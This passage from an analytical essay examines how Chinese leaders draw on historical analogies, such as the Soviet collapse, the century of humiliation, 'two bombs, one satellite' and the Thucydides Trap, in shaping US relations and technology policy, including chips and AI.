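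Containment also needs other countries to take part. They joined in against the Soviet Union partly because they traded little with it and feared its army. Most of them now trade heavily with China, and few outside Asia fear an invasion. The United States can probably still restrict a narrow set of goods made by a handful of companies, such as lithography machines, but it has little chance of organising a general embargo. Whatever people call the rivalry, the success of restrictions depends on the number of suppliers and their governments' willingness to cooperate. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) reported that American and European officials resumed a formal dialogue on China in December 2026 after a break of more than two years. A dialogue involves much less coordination than a committee that agrees on lists of restricted goods.

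Arms control is possible outside a cold war, but only between two sides that can badly hurt each other and can check what the other is doing. China has long refused to discuss limits on nuclear weapons while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American one. The obstacle to limits on AI is verification. An incident channel requires neither equal strength nor inspectors, which may be why the two governments could agree on one.

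Managed trade suits people who think interdependence will last. The Board of Trade lets each government promise purchases and cut tariffs on goods that neither considers sensitive, while both keep their controls on chips and minerals. In a similar Cold War deal, the Soviet Union agreed in 1975 to buy at least six million tonnes of American grain a year. When Jimmy Carter cut off most further sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought more from Argentina, and American farmers protested until Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981. China could likewise replace American soybeans, since it already buys most of its supply from Brazil. Rare earths are harder to replace, and until American factories have another source, Washington has a strong reason to keep the truce.

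## Chinese leaders' analogies in speeches and party documents

Chinese leaders have their own precedents for dealing with the United States. Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* counts 47 uses of the word "history" in Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Communist Party congress, nearly twice as many as in earlier leaders' reports. It is harder to tell whether these precedents affect decisions, because nobody outside the party has records like Valenti's notes of Johnson's meetings or Kennedy's tapes.

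### Speeches, films, leaks and archives

Published speeches show what the party wants people to hear, and those given in foreign capitals are also messages to other governments. Editors may have changed the words. In January 2013 Xi told the Central Committee why he thought the Soviet Union had fallen. The party first published a very short version, then a much longer one in its journal *Qiushi* in 2019. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), an English version of the longer text, notes that outsiders don't know what had changed in those six years. Wang, in *Xi Jinping's speech shows China's Communist Party is still haunted*, finds the timing significant because the People's Republic was about to turn 70, an age the Soviet Union never reached. The text is therefore better evidence of what the party wanted to teach in 2019 than of Xi's exact words in 2013.

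The party uses study campaigns to tell officials what to think. In 2022 party members across China watched a 94-minute film on the Soviet collapse. An eight-part film from 2006 had devoted one part to the privileges of Soviet officials, but the 2022 film left out both privilege and corruption. Sine suggests that the leaders may have changed their minds only about what their subordinates should worry about, and not about why the Soviet Union collapsed.

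Leaked texts can show what leaders say when they don't expect foreigners to read it, though a leader speaking to subordinates in private is still giving them instructions. In China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013), the journalist Gao Yu described a private speech that Xi gave in Guangdong province in December 2012. The Diplomat's *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013) reports that the New York Times independently confirmed the quotations. According to MCLC's *vows of change belie private warning*, the newspaper's source was a summary that had circulated among officials, so the wording might have been inexact. But in 2018 Xi strongly confirmed the most famous line by repeating it to senior officials and adding "As I said".

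Memoirs and archives are the best evidence of how leaders reached a decision, but they cover mainly the Mao era. The Foreign Ministry opened many files from before 1966, then closed most of them around 2013. Official document collections can mislead. One published in 1987 includes a telegram dated 2 October 1950 in which Mao Zedong told Stalin that China would send troops to Korea. The Russian archives hold a different message of the same date, in which Mao said that China would not send troops for the time being. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua concluded that the first text was a draft that Mao never sent.

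### Problems of translation

In Palladium's version of the January 2013 speech, a country chooses its "ideological system" based on whether that system can solve the country's problems. The English text in China Daily (2024) uses "political system" for the same Chinese word, *zhuyi*, the "-ism" in socialism. Readers could take the first version as a claim about beliefs and the second as a claim about institutions.

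Translators also lose allusions. In the leaked speech, Xi complained that when the Soviet party fell, nobody was "man enough" to resist. *Hoping for a Gorbachev in Today's China* (2013) traces the phrase to a poem by Lady Huarui, consort of a tenth-century ruler who lost his state. In the poem, 140,000 soldiers lay down their arms without a fight. Educated Chinese readers may therefore think of a dynasty's last days as well as the boast about toughness that English readers hear.

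Xi often speaks of "great changes unseen in a century". Sine connects the phrase with the Russian Revolution, because Xi first used it in 2017, a hundred years later. On this reading it suggests the rise of a communist power. But the phrase also recalls China's weakness, because it echoes Li Hongzhang, a Qing official who wrote in 1872 that the arrival of the Western powers was a change unseen in three thousand years.

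### The century of humiliation and Korea

The party dates the century of humiliation from the First Opium War, which began around 1840, to the communist victory in 1949. The usual lesson is that "the backward get beaten", which Stalin had already applied to Russia in 1931. Xi repeated it in November 2012, two weeks after becoming party leader. Hoover Institution researchers report that some people in China now compare American chip controls with that humiliation and speak of foreigners trying to "strangle" the country.

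The rule fits the Opium War, in which British steamships outclassed the Chinese fleet. It fits the war with Japan in 1894–95 less well. China had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy, but lost because of poor training, bad ammunition and a divided command. The comparison with chips is also partly backwards, because Britain attacked an empire that could not defend itself, whereas the United States restricts chips largely because it fears that China is catching up.

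As an explanation of policy, the rule excludes very little, which is the same weakness Khong found in containment. Almost any spending on technology is consistent with the rule.

Enough documents survive on Mao's decision to enter the Korean War to allow a better test. On 4 November 1950 China's political parties declared that the United States was following Japan's old route of conquest, through Korea into Manchuria and then the rest of China. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, occupied Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. But when Mao explained his decision in a telegram to Zhou Enlai on 13 October, he argued from the current situation that American troops on the Yalu would encourage China's enemies, tie down its army in the north-east and threaten the region's power supply.

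Everyone in Mao's circle remembered the Japanese invasion, so he may not have needed to mention it. Historians can also explain his choice without the analogy. Chen Jian stresses Mao's wish to keep the revolution going at home, and Shen stresses his need to win Stalin's trust. Here the analogy is clearer in the public justification than in the private reasoning, as the sceptics would expect.

### Two precedents for a trade dispute

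In September 1985, the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed at the Plaza Hotel in New York to bring down the dollar. It fell from about 240 yen to about 150 within a year. Japan then had a huge property and stock-market bubble, followed by a long slump. Many Chinese commentators conclude that Japan ruined itself by giving in to American pressure, and that China should not do the same.

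West Germany also signed the Plaza Accord but avoided a slump like Japan's. The International Monetary Fund found in 2011 that the stronger yen did not make Japan's slump inevitable. Japan had cut interest rates to soften the effect of the currency's rise and kept them low for too long, while its banks lent recklessly. A better lesson would be about how a government responds to a stronger currency.

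China let the yuan rise only gradually after July 2005, by about a fifth over three years. A slow rise is consistent with worry about the Plaza Accord, but Chinese exporters also wanted one. The leaders' discussions remain secret, so historians cannot tell which reason mattered more.

When Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, Chinese commentators turned to Mao's *On Protracted War*. In these 1938 lectures, Mao argued against those who expected Japan to conquer China and those who expected a quick Chinese victory. He predicted that the war would pass through a defensive stage, a stalemate and finally a counter-offensive. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman also posted a 1953 clip of Mao saying that China would fight in Korea for as long as the Americans wanted.

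Both texts prepare the Chinese public for hardship and signal to Washington that China will not surrender. They fit the trade war less well as guides to strategy. Japan occupied much of China in 1938, and Mao rejected any compromise that would leave it there. In a trade war both sides can compromise, and in May 2025 China and the United States agreed on a 90-day truce. China's negotiators may have been planning for a long contest, but the truce is not evidence of this, because a country that expected a short one could have made the same agreement.

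### Messages for Washington

In Seattle in 2015, Xi said that there was no such thing as the "Thucydides Trap", though countries could create one by miscalculating. He has since changed his wording. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked Trump whether their countries could overcome the trap and create a new model for relations between great powers, as Exame's *Armadilha de Tucídides* (2026) reports. At the White House on 24 September, he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (quoted in The Tribune's *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026)). The verb in Xinhua's Chinese text, *kuayue*, means to step or leap across, which suggests that the trap exists.

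De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’*, calls the trap China's favourite reference for relations with the United States. The phrase suits Xi because it describes the ruling power's fear as a cause of war, which puts much of the responsibility on Washington. It can also carry a warning. On the day he raised the trap with Trump, Xi told him that mishandling Taiwan could lead to a clash, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Chinese historians have used the phrase more critically. In 2019 Shen Zhihua and Yu Weimin published an article on how Stalin fell into the trap after 1945, which concerns the challenger's own choices.

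Chinese officials have long accused the United States of a "Cold War mentality", meaning that it builds alliances and restricts trade as though China were another Soviet Union. Xi did not use the phrase in his remarks at the White House arrival ceremony in September 2026. He said competition should be like a race, in which each runner tries to catch up with the other, not like a wrestling match. Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should use their respective strengths on AI instead of guarding against each other.

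At dinner that evening, Xi recalled friendly precedents. Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at state dinner held by Trump at the White House* (2026) includes the wartime air route over the Himalayas, the Chinese who rescued American pilots, and the table-tennis visits that helped to reopen relations in the 1970s. In October 2020, when relations were much worse, he had marked the anniversary of China's entry into the Korean War by saying that one must speak to invaders in a language they understand. China was America's ally until 1945 and its enemy by 1950, so Xi can choose whichever precedent suits current policy.

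### The Soviet collapse

Xi has returned to the fall of the Soviet Union in private as well as in public, which makes it the best candidate for an analogy that he believes. He was not the first to study it. In 1996 Jiang Zemin, then the party's leader, asked scholars to find the deeper causes, and more than 40 specialists met in Shanghai the following year. The lesson has changed several times since:

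| Date | Source | Main causes | Policy it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Many Chinese specialists | Stalin's rigid system and stagnation under Brezhnev | Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms |
| 2006 | Party film | Betrayal of Marxism, Western subversion, privilege | Ideological vigilance and action against corruption |
| 2012–13 | Xi's speeches | Loss of belief, attacks on Stalin, loss of control over the army | Tighter control of ideology and the army |
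| 2021 | Xi's remarks at a seminar | A privileged bureaucracy cut off from the people | "Common prosperity", a programme against inequality |
| 2022 | Party film | Attacks on Soviet history, Western subversion | Control of historical writing |

The first row comes from *Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (Li, 2018), which shows that Chinese specialists blamed Gorbachev less than Western writers had thought. The specialists' conclusions also helped Deng by suggesting that the party could survive through economic growth without political reform.

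In his January 2013 speech, Xi said that the complete rejection of Soviet history, including Lenin and Stalin, threw Soviet ideology into chaos, left party organisations at all levels barely functioning and cost the party its leadership of the army. He called this rejection "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its right to rule. A leaked passage in MCLC's *Xi Jinping's leaked speech* gives the army more weight. It says that the men who tried to save the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed because they lacked the means to use force.

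Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, and the Soviet Union lasted another 35 years. Much else happened in between, so the claim that the denunciation led to the collapse is weak by Levy's rule that consequences should follow soon after a cause. China is also a counterexample, since its Communist Party condemned the Cultural Revolution and criticised Mao in 1981 and stayed in power. Xi could reply that the party criticised Mao without rejecting him altogether, which is the distinction he draws.

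The account of the failed coup is also doubtful. The coup's leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Most Soviet officers still belonged to the party. The plotters had the means to use force, but they hesitated to order an assault on Boris Yeltsin's headquarters, and some commanders were unwilling to carry one out.

In *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, Zuo divides Chinese writers into two camps. Scholars of Marxist theory mostly blame Gorbachev for betraying socialism. Historians of the Soviet Union, who work from Russian sources, mostly blame the system that Stalin built. They point to officials' privileges, the war in Afghanistan, the mishandling of nationalities, and a government that concentrated on heavy industry and weapons while people queued for basic goods. Zuo belongs to this second camp,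 as does Han Kedi, who found that American policy had been fairly consistent and that the main causes of the collapse were internal. Han's findings contradict the party films.

Western historians also disagree about how much each cause contributed to the Soviet collapse, but few give ideology as much weight as Xi does. Vladislav Zubok blames Gorbachev's badly designed economic and political reforms. Chris Miller argues that powerful farming, industrial and military interests stopped Gorbachev from cutting the spending that was wrecking the budget. Serhii Plokhy emphasises the republics, above all Ukraine, where about 90 per cent of voters chose independence in December 1991. Xi's explanation contains some truth, because revelations about Stalin's crimes did discredit the party in the late 1980s, but by then shops were empty and republics were already demanding independence.

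Chinese officials treat the fall of the Soviet party and the break-up of the Soviet state as separate events, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* explains. This distinction helps test whether the Soviet analogy fits China. Russians made up only about half of the Soviet population, and the republics had a formal right to secede. More than 90 per cent of China's people are Han, and its provinces have no such right, so a similar break-up is unlikely. The party could still lose power through corruption, an economic slump or a split among its leaders.

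Xi raised the Soviet collapse within weeks of taking over, in closed meetings where he had no foreign audience. The party then attacked historical nihilism in internal directives, and in 2018 China adopted a law to protect the reputation of revolutionary heroes. Both the private remarks and the later policies are what one would expect if he believed the lesson he drew from the collapse.

However, the party had reached much the same diagnosis before the Soviet Union fell. In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, by Martin Dimitrov, Elizabeth Perry and colleagues, Perry notes that Jiang was already blaming historical nihilism for the Tiananmen protests and the fall of Eastern European governments in December 1989. A month earlier, Deng had accused the West of waging a war without gunsmoke. The rule that the party commands the army goes back to Mao in the 1920s and 1930s. The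 events of 1991 may have strengthened these beliefs but did not create them. Dimitrov thinks the current emphasis on ideology reflects the party's domestic priorities and has little to do with new research.

Zuo reports that research has slowed since 2014. Scholars published five volumes of a planned nine-volume Soviet history in 2013 and had not submitted the other four. The slowdown makes a mistaken lesson harder to correct. An official who asked Russell Alexander's question about what new fact would change your mind would need historians who were free to look for that fact.

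### "Two bombs, one satellite"

China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. These successes, known as "two bombs, one satellite", are the main precedent for Chinese technology policy under American restrictions. At a party meeting in September 2022, TIME reported, Xi called for breakthroughs in critical technology through the "whole nation system" behind the nuclear and space programmes. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to use the same approach for AI.

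The causal claim is that, after foreigners refused to help, China succeeded because its leaders concentrated money and talent on a few goals. Historians accept part of this. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, describes a programme that survived a famine and the withdrawal of Soviet experts. From 1962 Zhou Enlai led a special committee that could give orders to every ministry involved.

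The legend of self-reliance also understates foreign help. Shen Zhihua and Xia Yafeng show that Soviet aid in the 1950s was essential to starting the programme, even though Moscow limited the aid and then ended it. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, missiles and help with a uranium plant. Twenty-one of the 23 scientists whom the government honoured in 1999 had studied or worked abroad. An official who took this history seriously would try to keep foreign contacts open and worry about what China loses when its students stop going to American universities.

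Analogies to past successes also leave out failures. China put semiconductors into its state plans in 1956 and made its first integrated circuit in 1965, a year after its first atomic bomb test. It then fell far behind, under the same leaders and political system. In 1990 the government approved Project 908, a large chip factory that began production only in 1997, when its technology was years out of date. State mobilisation can therefore end in success or failure.

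Chips differ from bombs mainly in how one measures success. A bomb has to work once, at almost any cost, for a single customer, whereas a chip factory has to make millions of good chips at a price that phone companies and data centres will pay. Suppose making a chip takes 500 steps, and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. About 61 per cent of the chips will work (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If each step succeeds 99.8 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent will work, and each good chip will cost about two-thirds more. Engineers reach such precision by running a factory for years and learning from customers' complaints. Competitors also keep improving, so a chip that would have been impressive in 2020 may find few buyers in 2026.

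Chinese officials know this, which is why they speak of a *new* whole-nation system. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* dates the modern version to about 2019. Companies help set its goals, the market guides some of the money, and officials judge projects partly by whether anyone uses the results. Caixin Global's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026) describes the chip effort as a permanent national task that needs patience, a description that does not fit the bomb project. The system also lacks a single chain of command. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025) describes vague central orders that local governments interpret creatively, and some of these governments spent heavily on factories that never made a chip.

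American export controls may make the atomic bomb project a better analogy for China's chip industry. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best foreign chips has to accept worse domestic ones, so its supplier gains a captive customer, as a weapons laboratory has. In the commentary *Two Systems May Emerge as Global Chip Supply Chain Fractures*, Wei (2025), a leading chip scientist at Tsinghua University, considers a lasting division of the market possible. The bomb is also a fair model for narrow bottlenecks with a clear technical test, such as the lithography machine that Chinese engineers have been trying to build, but a poor one for selling processors abroad. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese success in AI, grew out of a private investment fund rather than a state project like the bomb.

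The comparison probably did not cause the chip policy. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* finds that official documents already tied semiconductors to national security in 2013–14, years before the new slogan and the main American controls. The precedent may have affected how officials organised the work, for example by leading them to place it under a central party commission, but outsiders would need the commission's papers to know.

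### The 863 Program and the cost of a race

Historians can follow one technology decision much more closely. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, in March 1983. In March 1986 four Chinese scientists wrote to Deng, warning that China would fall behind in strategic technology. Deng endorsed the letter within days, and the government launched the 863 Program that November, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. China's Ministry of Science and Technology identifies the scientists as Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun. All four had worked on the bombs or satellites.

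The record links the decision to the letter and the letter to a foreign programme, but the role of the earlier success is less certain. The political scientist Evan Feigenbaum argues in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) that the weapons scientists carried their way of working into civilian research, and the careers of the letter's writers support his argument. But they were responding to a current challenge and might have proposed something similar without the precedent.

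China's 863 Program divided a modest budget among seven fields, including biology, energy and new materials, rather than trying to build a missile shield. Chinese writers often contrast such restraint with the Soviet Union, which they say exhausted itself in an arms race. The Soviet military did take a very large share of the economy, perhaps 15 per cent or more, though Moscow never spent heavily on matching Reagan's shield. Deng could not have learned this lesson from the Soviet collapse, which was still five years away when he approved the program.

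The same warning would apply to AI if China tried to match American spending on data centres. Xi raised a related worry in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to build up AI, computing power and electric vehicles. But he was criticising waste and duplication at home, and the published remarks do not mention the Soviet Union. No known decision on AI can be traced to the Soviet arms race, and Dimitrov notes that Chinese scholars no longer study how military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse.

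### A map in the palace

Chinese officials often say that the country missed earlier industrial revolutions and must not miss the next. In June 2014 Xi gave the country's leading scientists an example. In 1708 the Kangxi emperor ordered Jesuit missionaries to map his empire. Ten years later they produced one of the best maps in the world, but the court locked it away as a secret. The missionaries took their data to Europe, where people came to know China's geography better than the Chinese did. Xi concluded that science achieves nothing if society does not use it.

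This lesson favours spreading AI through hospitals and factories over building the single most powerful model. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Using other evidence, Jeffrey Ding similarly argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies widely.

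Kangxi's map illustrates the point but is weak evidence for it. Historians have offered many reasons why China did not industrialise when Britain did, including the location of its coal and the price of its labour, and keeping a map secret can have made little difference. The planners also had a much closer model in "Internet Plus", which the government launched in 2015 to bring online services into ordinary businesses. The government gave the AI plan nearly the same name.
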